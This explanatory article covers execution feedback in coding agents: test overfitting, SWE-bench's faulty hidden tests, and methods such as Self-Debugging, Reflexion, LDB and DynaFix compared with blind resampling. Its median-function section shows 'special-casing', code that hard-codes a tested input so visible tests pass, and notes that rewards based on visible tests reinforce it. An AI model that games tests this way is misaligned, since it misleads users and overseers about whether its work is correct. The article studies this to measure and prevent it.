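# Execution feedback from visible tests in agentic coding

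## Tests, runs and revisions in a coding episode

A coding agent is a language model that works on a program through a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and returns the output. The agent starts from a task, such as a bug report or the description of a missing function, and can open files, edit them and execute code before it submits a result. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the instructions to the submitted program.

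A coding agent runs the tests available to it, reads what failed, changes the program and runs the tests again. Each such cycle is a round. Execution feedback is whatever running the code returns to the agent, from a bare pass or fail to several screens of error output. This feedback predictably helps the agent pass the tests it can run. Researchers use tests that the agent never gets to run to measure whether the program also becomes correct on other inputs.

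### A test and its failure

A test is a short piece of code that runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result. The check is an assertion, a statement that must be true. In Python, an `assert` statement raises an error when its condition is false. The documentation for *unittest*, Python's built-in testing library, describes a test case as a single scenario to set up and check. A test suite is a collection of tests, and a test runner executes the suite and lists the failures.

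Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Invent with Python, a collection of programming exercises, sets the same problem and gives the definition: the middle number once the list is in order or, for a list of even length, the average of the two middle numbers. The agent's first program takes the element in the middle position without sorting:

```python
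def median(numbers):
    return numbers[len(numbers) // 2]
```

Two tests are available to it:

```python
from median import median

def test_three():
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2

def test_one():
    assert median([5]) == 5
```

The program passes on `[5]` and fails on `[3, 1, 2]`, where the middle position holds a 1. A common test runner for Python is pytest, and in the format that pytest's *Get Started* guide shows, the failure looks like this:

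```
    def test_three():
>       assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
E       assert 1 == 2
E        +  where 1 = median([3, 1, 2])

test_median.py:4: AssertionError
```

The line after `>` is the assertion that failed. The lines after `E` show the value the program returned, 1, the value the test expected, 2, and the call that produced the 1. The file and line number come last. This kind of output is called an error trace. Sometimes the program crashes before the test reaches an assertion, or the test file cannot import a function it needs. The trace then lists the calls that led to the line that raised the error.

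### Write, run, read, revise, submit

The agent has now written a program, run the tests and read the result. It next has to work out from `assert 1 == 2` what to change. One revision sorts the list first:

```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

Another leaves the fault where it was and adds an exception for the input that failed:

```python
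def median(numbers):
    if numbers == [3, 1, 2]:
        return 2
    return numbers[len(numbers) // 2]
```

This is special-casing, which means writing code that returns the right answer for the tested inputs without solving the general problem. The same error trace can lead to either revision, because it points to a mistake about order and also contains the answer that the special case copies. Either program passes both tests when the agent reruns them, so the agent submits. Two further tests that the agent could not run then determine the score.

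| Program | `[3,1,2]`, visible, expects 2 | `[5]`, visible, expects 5 | `[1,2,3,4]`, hidden, expects 2.5 | `[9,7,8]`, hidden, expects 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Sorting program | 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Special-casing program | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Both revised programs fail on `[1,2,3,4]` because neither averages the two middle numbers. Only the sorting program returns the correct median for `[9,7,8]`. It has an ordinary bug, the missing even-length case, while the special-casing program improves on the first attempt only for the list in the test. An agent could have found the even-length rule in the definition of the median, but no visible test checked for it.

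### Which tests the agent can see

A test is visible if the agent can get its result during the episode, whether or not the agent can read the test's code. A test is still visible if the scaffold runs it and returns only "failed". A hidden test runs only after submission, to score the program.

Some visible tests come with the task as worked examples. HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021, stores each prompt separately from the tests that score the answer. In the copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, the prompt for the greatest common divisor problem gives the results for (3, 5) and (25, 15), while the scoring tests use four other pairs. But for the problem that asks for the sorted unique elements of a list, the only scoring test repeats the example in the prompt, so a program that gave the right answer only for that list would pass.

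In a larger codebase, the agent can also run the repository's existing tests, which check that current behaviour still works. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, note that these tests seldom cover the bug the agent has to fix, and that the agent does not know which of them should pass after the fix.

The tests an agent writes for itself may be wrong. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026) describes a bug that appears only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks the empty list fixes the common case and writes a test for that case, which passes. Asking for more tests may not help, because the same oversight affects all of them. In the median task, an agent that didn't consider even-length lists would test only odd-length ones.

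Ahmed and colleagues give an example from Django, a Python web framework. In the issue, Django's admin pages displayed JSON values in Python's notation, with single quotation marks instead of double ones. A model wrote a test from the issue using one simple value. The first patch failed this test, and a revised patch passed. The hidden tests also included a value that JSON cannot represent. The page should have displayed that value in Python's notation, but the revised code returned the placeholder for an empty field.

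### Two measures

Research on test feedback often uses two measures. The change in hidden-test success after revision is the share of tasks whose program passes all the hidden tests after revision, minus the share whose program passed them all before. This equals the share of tasks that revision repaired minus the share that it broke. The overfitting rate is the share of programs that fail the hidden tests among those that pass the visible ones.

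With `[9,7,8]` as the only hidden test, sorting turns a failure into a success, and special-casing changes nothing. Both programs pass the visible tests but one fails the hidden test, so the overfitting rate is 50%. If `[1,2,3,4]` is added, both programs fail the hidden tests and the overfitting rate rises to 100%. The success rate and the overfitting rate therefore both depend on how demanding the hidden tests are. The overfitting rate also does not distinguish a program that special-cases the visible tests from one that is merely incomplete.

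Ahmed and colleagues used 449 real repository tasks and visible tests that a model had generated from the issue text. Before any revision, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the generated test, but 50 of those failed the hidden tests, an overfitting rate of 21.8%. The researchers then put the remaining 220 patches through a revision loop of at most 15 iterations. Another 22 passed the generated test, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests, which raised the overfitting rate to 25.5% (64 of 251).

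Revision still helped slightly. Of the 22 programs, eight passed the hidden tests, but one of these had already passed them before revision, and two other tasks went from solved to unsolved. The net gain was five tasks, about one percentage point over the whole set. The overfitting rate rose even though more programs were correct, because it counts only programs that pass their visible test. Revision added 22 programs to that count, and most of them were wrong, as they had been before. A rising overfitting rate therefore does not prove that feedback did harm.

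### Environment, policy and reward

So far, feedback has changed only the program, and the model has retained nothing after the episode. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself by training it on scored attempts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people across the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe an environment as the actions available to the model and the surroundings that determine their effects. For a coding task, the surroundings might be a repository at a particular commit, with an operating system and tools. In their account, a grader scores each attempt, often by running tests, and the training procedure uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They warn that usage of these terms varies across the field and that the line between an environment and a task is blurry.

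The policy is the model under training, seen as a rule that picks the next action from what it has observed so far. The reward is the score. Tao and colleagues write the revision loop in these terms. Let x be the issue and the original code, and π the policy. The first patch is a draw from the policy given the task:

p₀ ~ π( · | x)

Running the tests on patch pₜ gives evidence Eₜ, a pass or fail together with the output. After a failure the next patch is a draw given the task, the history h of the conversation and tool calls, the last patch and the evidence:

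pₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | x, hₜ₊₁, pₜ, Eₜ)

Their scaffold submits the patch as soon as it passes and allows at most five revisions. The reward does not appear in either formula. The policy observes execution feedback during the episode, while the reward comes afterwards and is used to update the weights. A designer can use the same test for both or different tests for each.

In the median task, if the reward depends on the two visible tests, the sorting program and the special-casing program both get full marks, and training strengthens the habits behind each. If it depends on a hidden test with `[9,7,8]`, only the sorting program gets any reward. If the program must also pass a hidden test with `[1,2,3,4]`, neither does. Barber and Denain explain that common training algorithms learn by comparing attempts at the same task, so they learn nothing from a task on which every attempt gets the same score.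 Several of the people they interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3% for that reason. A harder hidden test therefore improves the reward only once some attempt passes it.

### SWE-bench and its imperfect hidden tests

Much of the evidence on test feedback comes from *SWE-bench*, a benchmark of real repository repairs. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python repositories on GitHub. They selected merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the test files. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept only tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The agent receives the issue text and the old code, and submits a patch, a set of edits. To resolve the task, the patch must make the failing tests pass (fail-to-pass) without breaking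 tests that already passed (pass-to-pass). The median task has 51 extra tests for old behaviour. The resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved, and the best model in the original experiments reached 1.96%.

SWE-bench has several variants. Its creators, Jimenez and colleagues, also made Lite, a subset of 300 tasks that are more self-contained. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers had checked, which became the standard version for evaluating agents. Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Multi-SWE-bench has a Java track, which *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) uses alongside Verified. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduced a version that is regularly updated with new issues. The best agent resolved 19.25%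 of its tasks at a time when leading agents reported over 60% on Verified.

Hidden tests decide what counts as correct, but they have faults too. The best-documented case is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and enforced implementation details. In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had other faults.

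One of the narrow cases comes from pylint, a Python code checker. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task, so many valid solutions fail with an import error. A wide case comes from the mathematics library SymPy. The original change fixed three issues and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

OpenAI picked the tasks for being hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, a sixth of the 500. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, give a somewhat higher estimate. They had two language models judge every task in Verified and flagged 23% as having tests stricter than the specification. They also had a model loosen the tests on flagged tasks and regraded patches that had failed, and 61% of those patches now passed. Loosening can let bad patches through, though, and when Aggarwal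 and Hu loosened the tests on unflagged tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed. The gap between the two figures is therefore better evidence of overly strict tests than the 61% alone.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or verbatim details of the problem statement for some tasks, and it stopped reporting Verified scores. The news site The Decoder pointed to a possible strategic motive, because a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, judged about 30% of the public tasks broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some of those tasks had tests that an incomplete fix could pass.

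Strict and weak hidden tests distort the two measures in opposite directions. A hidden test that required the median of an empty list to be `None`, which the task does not specify, would reject a correct program that raises an error, making the gain from feedback look too small and the overfitting rate too high. A hidden suite containing only `[9,7,8]` would miss the bug in the sorting program. Comparing the same agent with and without feedback on the same tasks removes some of the distortion, because both versions are scored with the same faulty tests, but not all of it. In some experiments the agent receives oracle feedback, which is output from the official scoring tests. On the pylint task that output would include the missing name `get_annotation`, and an agent that then passed would have done so because the feedback revealed a requirement the task had left out.

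## Turning a failure message into a revised program

After a failed test, the scaffold selects what to include in the model's next prompt. The methods in this section change only that text, not the model's weights. For example, the first median program returned 1 for `[3, 1, 2]`, where the test expected 2. The next prompt could contain any of the following.

| Kind of feedback | Where it comes from | Example for the median program |
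|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Scaffold | The program above is wrong. Please fix it. |
| Unit-test result | Test runner | `median([3, 1, 2])` returned 1, expected 2. |
| Code explanation | Model | The function returns the element at the middle position of the list. |
| Model-written trace | Model | The list has 3 elements, 3 // 2 is 1, and the element at position 1 is 1. |
| Self-critique | Model | I assumed that the list was already in order. I should sort it first. |
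| Recorded trace | Logging during the run | `numbers = [3, 1, 2]`, return value 1. |

A model can get its own explanation, trace or critique wrong. The test runner and the recorded trace show what happened during the run.

### Self-Debugging

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, put a few worked examples of debugging in the prompt and had models repair their own programs. Each round has up to three steps: the model writes a program, explains it line by line or traces its execution on a sample input, and then receives a message in the prompt about the program's correctness. The message comes from unit tests if the task has any, and otherwise from the model's own judgement. The loop stops when the program is judged correct or after ten rounds, though most successful repairs needed at most three.

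The researchers used three benchmarks. The MBPP test set has 500 short Python problems with three tests each, of which one was in the prompt and two were hidden for scoring. TransCoder problems require translating a C++ function into Python. All ten tests for each problem are in the prompt, so a gain there means only that more programs pass tests the model can see. Spider problems require writing an SQL database query and come with no tests.

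The table gives the percentage of MBPP problems solved by two OpenAI models, the code model Codex and GPT-4. In the last two columns, the scaffold did not run the visible test, and the model judged its own program.

| Feedback | Codex, test run | GPT-4, test run | Codex, no run | GPT-4, no run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 61.4 | 72.8 | 61.4 | 72.8 |
| Bare verdict | 68.2 | 78.8 | 57.6 | 76.0 |
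| Unit-test result | 69.4 | 80.6 | – | – |
| With code explanation | 69.8 | 80.4 | 64.4 | 76.0 |
| With model-written trace | 70.8 | 80.2 | 66.2 | 76.4 |

Most of the gain came from telling the model only whether its program was right or wrong. For GPT-4, this verdict accounted for 6.0 of the 7.8 points gained from full test results, and explanations and traces added nothing further. The verdict shows which programs need revising and which should stay as they are. When Codex had to judge this itself, without explanations, its final programs scored 3.8 points lower than its first ones.

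The MBPP experiment probably understates how much detailed feedback helps, though. The prompt included the visible test from the start, so the model already had the expected value. A full test result added only the value the program had returned or the error it had raised.

The detail of the feedback mattered more on TransCoder, where GPT-4 went from 77.3% to 80.9% when told only whether its program was correct and to 88.8% when given test results. Over 30% of the successful repairs dealt with differences between C++ and Python, which are easier to see once the code has run. Without test execution, GPT-4 gained about one point and GPT-3.5 gained nothing. Both tended to judge their own first programs correct. On Spider, Codex improved from 81.3% to 84.1% by explaining its queries, but the other three models gained about one point at most.

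In 60 to 70% of the successful repairs on TransCoder and MBPP, the first program was close to correct but returned a wrong value. Reordering the function's arguments or matching their types was enough to fix over 10% of the first programs on MBPP. A test call shows the order and type of the arguments even when the task description does not, so visible tests help partly by completing the specification.

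### Reflexion and the written self-critique

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds a memory of critiques from earlier attempts. One model acts, an evaluator scores the attempt, and another model call writes a short critique of what went wrong, which goes into the prompt for the next attempt. On programming tasks, the evaluator runs up to six tests that the model wrote from the task description. If they all pass, the agent submits the program. Otherwise, the next prompt contains the failed program, the test results and the critique. The memory holds one critique for programming tasks and up to three for other tasks.

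Shinn and colleagues object that Self-Debugging relies on the benchmark's own tests, which they consider unfair when the score is meant to reflect a single submission. Reflexion writes its own tests instead, so it depends on the quality of those tests.

Reflexion raised the share of HumanEval problems GPT-4 solved from 80.1% to 91.0%. On 40 hard LeetCode problems, it raised the share from 7.5% to 15.0%, or from three problems to six. On the Python version of MBPP, it did worse than GPT-4 alone, solving 77.1% of problems compared with 80.1%.

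Shinn and colleagues trace this to the tests the model wrote. Among the MBPP programs that passed those tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. These are overfitting rates, with the model's own tests as the visible tests. When a wrong program passes, the agent stops and submits it.

That explains why Reflexion gained little on MBPP, but not why it scored below the baseline. A wrong first program that passes the model's own tests would have failed without Reflexion too. To score below the baseline, the agent must also have broken correct programs, unless its first attempts happened to be worse. Such damage is plausible because 59% of the programs that failed the model's own tests on MBPP were correct, so the loop often asked the model to repair working code. Shinn and colleagues hoped that the critique would expose the faulty test in such cases and that the model would keep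 its program.

Reflexion reports results with parts of its method removed, using the 50 hardest HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of them. It also solved 60% with tests but no critique, 52% with a critique but no tests, and 68% with both. Without tests, the agent could not tell when to stop and went on editing correct programs.

Shinn and colleagues conclude that trial and error without a written critique is ineffective on harder tasks, but their eight-point difference on 50 problems amounts to only four programs. In the Self-Debugging experiments, GPT-4 gained nearly eight points on MBPP from test results alone. The critique may matter more in Rust or on harder problems. It did not help a weak open model, starchat-beta, which solved 26% of HumanEval both with and without Reflexion.

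### Values from inside the run

A test result contains a program's final value but not the steps that produced it. *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (Haque, Babkin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a function called `search` defines an inner helper function to do the searching but never calls it. The test output is "Expected 6 but got None". The execution trace, which lists each line as it ran, shows that the program set an index to 0, defined the helper and returned `None` without running any of the searching code.

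*Debug like a Human* (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024) applies this idea in LDB, a debugger for models to use. LDB splits a program into basic blocks, stretches of code that always run from beginning to end, and runs the program on a visible test it has failed. It records the values of the variables after each block, and the model judges block by block whether they fit the task description. The model then rewrites the program with those judgements in the prompt. Loops can produce very long traces, so LDB gives the model only a sample of the blocks.

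With GPT-3.5, LDB raised the HumanEval score from 73.8% to 82.9%. Self-Debugging with code explanations reached 81.1% from the same initial programs, so the recorded values added 1.8 points, or three problems. On MBPP the difference was 1.6 points. Zhong and colleagues had to reimplement Self-Debugging because its code was not public, which makes such small differences less certain. They attribute the gain to the mistakes models make when they work out variable values without running the code.

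Haque and colleagues tested that explanation by asking GPT-4 to write the traces of programs it had not run. Its trace exactly matched the real one for 50% of correct student programs and 26% of faulty ones. On a more varied set of programs, the exact-match rate fell to 15%.

Their main experiment tested whether a real trace helps a model that already has the error message. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 repaired faulty programs from three datasets: student exercises (Refactory), HumanEval problems in Java with bugs inserted, and submissions to programming contests (RunBugRun). Each prompt contained one failing test, and the model had a single attempt. The table gives the percentage of fixes that passed all the tests. For the last column, another GPT-4 model first shortened the trace.

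| Model and dataset | Error message | With recorded trace | With shortened trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Refactory | 52.5 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| GPT-3.5, HumanEval-Java | 38.0 | 33.4 | 43.0 |
| GPT-3.5, RunBugRun | 46.5 | 44.5 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4, Refactory | 79.1 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4, HumanEval-Java | 49.3 | 51.1 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4, RunBugRun | 52.9 | 55.8 | 57.0 |

The recorded trace raised the score in two of the six settings, both with GPT-4, and lowered it in the other four. Trace length was part of the problem. Some traces had more than 10,000 entries, and the researchers cut off prompts that grew too long. On two of the datasets, failed fixes came from longer traces than successful ones did, although harder programs may also produce longer traces. On Refactory, the successful fixes came from longer traces.

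Shortened traces worked better than the error message in four settings and worse only on Refactory. However, a stronger model wrote the summaries for GPT-3.5, so they may have included some of that model's own analysis of the bug.

### DynaFix

*DynaFix* (Huang, Xu et al., 2025) reports much larger gains from runtime information. To repair Java programs, DynaFix inserts probes into the compiled code and records local variables, the branches taken and the chain of function calls. The model receives this record with the faulty function and writes a new version, which the system runs against the project's tests. If the patch compiles but fails the tests, DynaFix traces the patched program for the next prompt. It makes up to seven fresh starts, with up to five refinements each.

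In one of the researchers' examples, a function adds up squared differences until the total is too large for its integer type and wraps round to −1,981,357,295. The test fails with only a `NullPointerException`, an error about a missing object. When the researchers renamed the variables and rearranged the code, a model working from that error added a useless check for missing objects. The recorded total points to the real cause, because a sum of squares cannot be negative.

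GPT-4o repaired 63 of 483 single-function bugs from the Java benchmark Defects4J when given only the code. It repaired 72 when also given the exception message, and 102 when given runtime information in a single prompt. The full DynaFix loop repaired 186.

The loop also gives the model many more attempts, so part of the rise from 102 to 186 may come from the attempts alone. Blind resampling, in which the model writes a fresh program without seeing the failure, is meant to measure that part. A second experiment separates the two effects better. On 255 of the bugs, with the same search limits throughout, the loop repaired 71 without any runtime information and 100 with all of it. Removing the variable values reduced the number of repairs by 15, removing the branches by 14, and removing the function calls by 9. The version without any runtime information received only the faulty function, so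 the experiment does not show how much traces add to an ordinary error message inside a loop.

DynaFix also uses the benchmark's own test suite to decide when to stop, which is oracle feedback. Huang and colleagues therefore inspected the passing patches by hand and counted only those equivalent to the developer's fix. In the main experiments, DynaFix was given the function to repair. The manual check mattered most when the system had to find the faulty code itself. In that setting, 123 patches passed every test, but only 68 were correct.

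DynaFix's single-prompt results are the fairest comparison with those of Haque and colleagues. Runtime information raised GPT-4o's repair rate from 14.9% to 21.1%, a gain of about six points, while the best gain from a full recorded trace in Haque and colleagues' experiment was about three. The starting message probably explains some of the difference, because their prompts already included the expected and actual values for a short program, whereas a Java exception may reveal little about the cause. DynaFix also had trouble with long traces. On 347 bugs that spanned several functions, a single prompt with runtime information repaired 15, against 13 with the exception message, and the full loop repaired 25. Huang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the size of the traces and the cuts needed to fit them into the prompt.

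ReInFix, a competing method that searches for useful code and past fixes, repaired 245 of the 483 bugs, while DynaFix with GPT-4 repaired 236. Fixes for these well-known bugs may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers also tested both methods on 44 bugs from after GPT-4's training data ended. DynaFix repaired 26 of these and ReInFix 21. On rewritten versions of 467 Defects4J bugs, with the more recent model DeepSeek-V3.2, DynaFix repaired 214 and ReInFix 162.

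Newer systems are more selective about what they record. In *From Guessing to Seeing* (2026), a model chooses where to log values, and the prompt prioritizes the program's state just before the failure. *TraceCoder* (2026) combines runtime traces with a history of earlier repairs, so the model can avoid repeating a failed one. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) favours interactive debuggers that return short summaries an agent can use. These debuggers let the agent pause a program and look at its variables.

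### Debugging or choosing among samples

A scaffold can ask for many programs and use the tests to choose one, instead of repairing a single program. In the Self-Debugging results on MBPP, Codex solved 61.4% of problems with one program and at most 70.8% after debugging it. With ten programs and no debugging, it solved 72.2%. The scaffold discarded programs that failed the visible test and chose one with the most common output among the rest. Debugging the chosen program then raised the score to 75.6%.

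In *DOCE*, Li, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) studied this choice with four open models of 7 to 16 billion parameters, each of which wrote 50 programs per problem. The benchmarks were versions of HumanEval and MBPP with many more tests, and LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. For the smallest CodeLlama model on the extended HumanEval, a randomly chosen program was correct 30.2% of the time. Filtering on the visible tests raised this to 59.7%, and a majority vote on the outputs raised it to 70.1%. Picking a correct program whenever there was one would have reached 76.2%. The vote needs the inputs of the scoring tests, though not their expected outputs, and an agent would normally have to invent such inputs.

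Li and colleagues then added debugging with unit-test results. Without the filter, three rounds of debugging on the chosen program beat the vote alone in six of twelve combinations of model and benchmark. With the filter, debugging beat the vote in only three, by at most 0.4 points. They infer that filtering can account for part of the improvement credited to Self-Debugging. Once the scaffold has discarded every program that fails the visible tests, those tests reveal few errors to correct.

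Debugging all 50 programs once and choosing afterwards worked better. With the filter, it beat plain selection in nine of the twelve combinations, usually by one to three points and once by 6.2. It required generating up to 50 more programs per problem, so the comparison does not show whether another 50 fresh samples would have done as well.

### HumanEval and MBPP as history

With feedback, the models of 2023 and 2024 soon had little left to gain on HumanEval. Zhong and colleagues ran LDB on programs that Reflexion had produced and reached 95.1% in 2024, leaving eight of the 164 problems unsolved. That year, a model with only 6.7 billion parameters reached 90.7% on the extended version of HumanEval in the DOCE experiments, by selection alone. On the extended MBPP, the best results of the small models in these experiments were just under 83%.

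Debugging also helped less when the first attempts were better. On HumanEval, LDB with GPT-3.5 as the debugger raised the score of GPT-3.5's own programs by 9.1 points and that of GPT-4's programs by 2.4. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, debugging all 50 programs lowered the score slightly, to 90.4%.

Several generations of models have followed, and developers now compare them mainly on longer tasks, such as the repository repairs in SWE-bench. A gain of eight points on short functions in 2023 is therefore a poor guide to how much the same error message would help a current agent, which has to find the relevant code and choose which tests to run before it sees a failure.

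## Whether the failure message beats a fresh attempt

A loop that shows a model its failures also gives the model more attempts, and a later attempt can succeed by luck. Most of the gains in the previous section were measured by comparing several attempts with one. Researchers measure what the failure message adds by comparing the loop with blind resampling, in which every attempt starts from the original task alone.

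### What k attempts achieve without feedback

Let q be the probability that one fresh program is correct. The program is wrong with probability 1 − q, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them are wrong with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The probability that at least one is correct is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Suppose a model writes a correct median function 30% of the time. In five blind attempts, it gets at least one right 83% of the time. With a scaffold that shows it each failure message and allows five attempts in all, the same model reaches 80%. Feedback seems to add 50 percentage points over a single attempt, but the result is 3 points lower than with five blind attempts.

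The blind scaffold still submits the first program that passes the visible tests, but it doesn't show the model the test results.

The formula counts a task as solved if any of the k programs is correct. A real scaffold with weak visible tests can do worse, because a wrong program may pass those tests before a correct one appears. Most of the studies below ignore this problem and count a task as solved if any attempt passes the scoring tests.

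### Equal budgets for repair and resampling

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compares repair with the same number of programs sampled without feedback. In the repair condition, the model first writes several programs for a task. For each one that fails, it reads the error message, explains the error and writes one or more repairs. First drafts and repairs both count toward the total. The paper tests Code Llama with 13 billion parameters, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on 300 problems from APPS, a harder collection of interview and contest problems.

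The gains from repair over blind resampling were small and depended on how the attempts were split between new programs and repairs. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs for each APPS problem and repaired each failure once, it solved 1.05 times as many problems as with 20 blind samples. When it wrote two programs and repaired each up to ten times, it solved 0.97 times as many as with 22 blind samples. Repair improved on resampling by up to 8% for GPT-4 on APPS and up to 10% for Code Llama on HumanEval. GPT-3.5 gained little on APPS as a whole but up to 34% on the competition-level problems.

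Olausson and colleagues explain why it is hard to predict whether repairing a failed program will work better than writing a new one. On an easy task, a model is more likely to repair its program successfully, but it is also more likely to get a new one right. Starting with many different programs raises the chance that one of them is close enough to fix.

The researchers also tested whether GPT-4's own explanations of its errors were limiting repair. Sixteen people wrote two explanations for each of 40 failed GPT-4 programs, and GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. With the human explanations, 52.6% of the repairs passed, compared with 33.3% with GPT-4's own. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. GPT-4 could evidently use a good diagnosis but often could not produce one from the error.

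The loop in these experiments used oracle feedback, meaning results from the full set of scoring tests. The results therefore compare two ways of passing known tests, on problems that a single short program can solve.

### Placebo feedback on small models

A retry prompt usually contains both the failed program and information about the failure. Placebo feedback, a message that looks like feedback but carries no information about what went wrong, separates their effects. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) used it with Qwen2.5-Coder models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the 378 problems of MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP. Each model wrote one program per problem and, if that failed, had up to eight retries under one of four conditions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

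| Condition | What the retry prompt adds to the task | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program only | – | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Blind resampling | Nothing | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Placebo | The failed program and a notice that it is wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Feedback | The failed program, the failing input, and the expected and actual values | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Reflection | The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

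Feedback scored 0.0, 2.6 and 0.8 points higher than the placebo at the three sizes, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The 2.6 points at 3B amount to ten problems, so the experiment may have missed a small benefit. If anything, the design favored feedback, because the failing inputs in the prompt came from the tests that scored the programs.

Showing the model its failed program lowered scores at 1.5B and 3B, where the placebo condition scored 6.1 and 6.9 points below blind resampling. At 7B the gap was only about two points, which chance could explain. Without the blind condition, feedback would have looked like a success, because it raised the 1.5B score by 12.2 points over the first program. Blind resampling raised that score by 18.3 points with about half as many output tokens.

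Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, because a model that sees its previous program tends to write it again. When the prompt included the previous attempt, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. Longer prompts alone did not explain the loss, since adding two solved examples from other tasks did not measurably change the scores. The penalty also appeared in DeepSeek-Coder, a different model family, at 13.8 points for the 1.3B model and 4.5 for the 6.7B model. Across six configurations, the penalty shrank as the quality of the first attempt rose, as expected if the harm from anchoring depends on how bad the first program is.

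There is evidence that the content of the message matters for even smaller models. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 model-task pairs for which eight earlier programs had all failed the visible tests. Each condition allowed four new programs, and a program had to pass hidden tests as well to count as a success. Blind resampling solved 26 of the 290. Showing the model its failed code without test results solved 8, and showing the code with generic advice in the same format as real feedback solved 11. Showing the code with up to six failed assertions from the visible tests also solved 26.

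In that experiment, the failed assertions offset the harm of showing the code but did not beat a fresh attempt. The advantage over the placebo also reversed in a small separate sample of 60 pairs. In a second experiment, *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) gave models guidance based on error patterns from earlier failures. On 40 hard cases, the real guidance led to 10 successes and the placebo to 12, judged this time by the visible tests alone.

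### Editing the lines that the tests implicate

Failed tests can also indicate where a program is wrong. Fault localization uses them to rank lines by suspicion. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, scored each line with the Ochiai formula:

s = n_f / √(N_f × (n_f + n_p))

Here N_f is the number of failing tests, and n_f and n_p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line. Suppose a median program sorts the list and has separate branches for odd and even lengths, but returns a single element in the even branch. The tests on `[3,1,2]` and `[5]` pass, and the test on `[1,2,3,4]` fails. The line in the even branch ran only in the failing test, so it scores 1. The sorting line ran in all three tests and scores 1/√3, or 0.58. The line in the odd branch scores 0. The sorting program from the first section has no branches, so every line runs in every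 test and all the lines tie.

Jha tested three models of 26 to 32 billion parameters on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and recent LiveCodeBench problems, all single functions or classes in Python. Of the models' first programs, 488 failed the full tests. Of these, 212 passed every public test, so a loop would have submitted them with no failure to react to. Only 44 of the 488, or 9.0%, failed a public test and also gave a usable location to edit.

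Jha concludes that a repair loop that waits for a visible failure could act on only 9.0% of these programs. That is true of localization, but 276 of the programs (57%) did not pass the public tests, so a loop that needs only an error message could have acted on many more.

Because 44 programs are too few for a firm comparison, Jha also located faults with up to 80 extra tests per task, which a deployed loop would not have. This raised the number of usable programs to 177. For each program, the model then made 16 attempts of each of three kinds: writing a whole new program, replacing only the most suspicious lines, and, as a placebo, replacing a random stretch of code of the same length. The table gives the percentage of individual attempts that passed every test.

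| Tests used to locate the fault | Programs | Fresh program | Suspicious lines | Random lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests | 44 | 12.4 | 10.7 | 4.5 |
| Public and extra tests | 176 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

One of the 177 programs had no fresh attempts for comparison. With the extra tests, fresh programs did clearly better, solving 40 tasks that localized editing did not and missing only three that it solved. With only the public tests, the difference of 1.7 points could be chance. Knowing the location probably helped, because editing the suspicious lines worked better than editing random ones, but this advantage was not significant for any single model.

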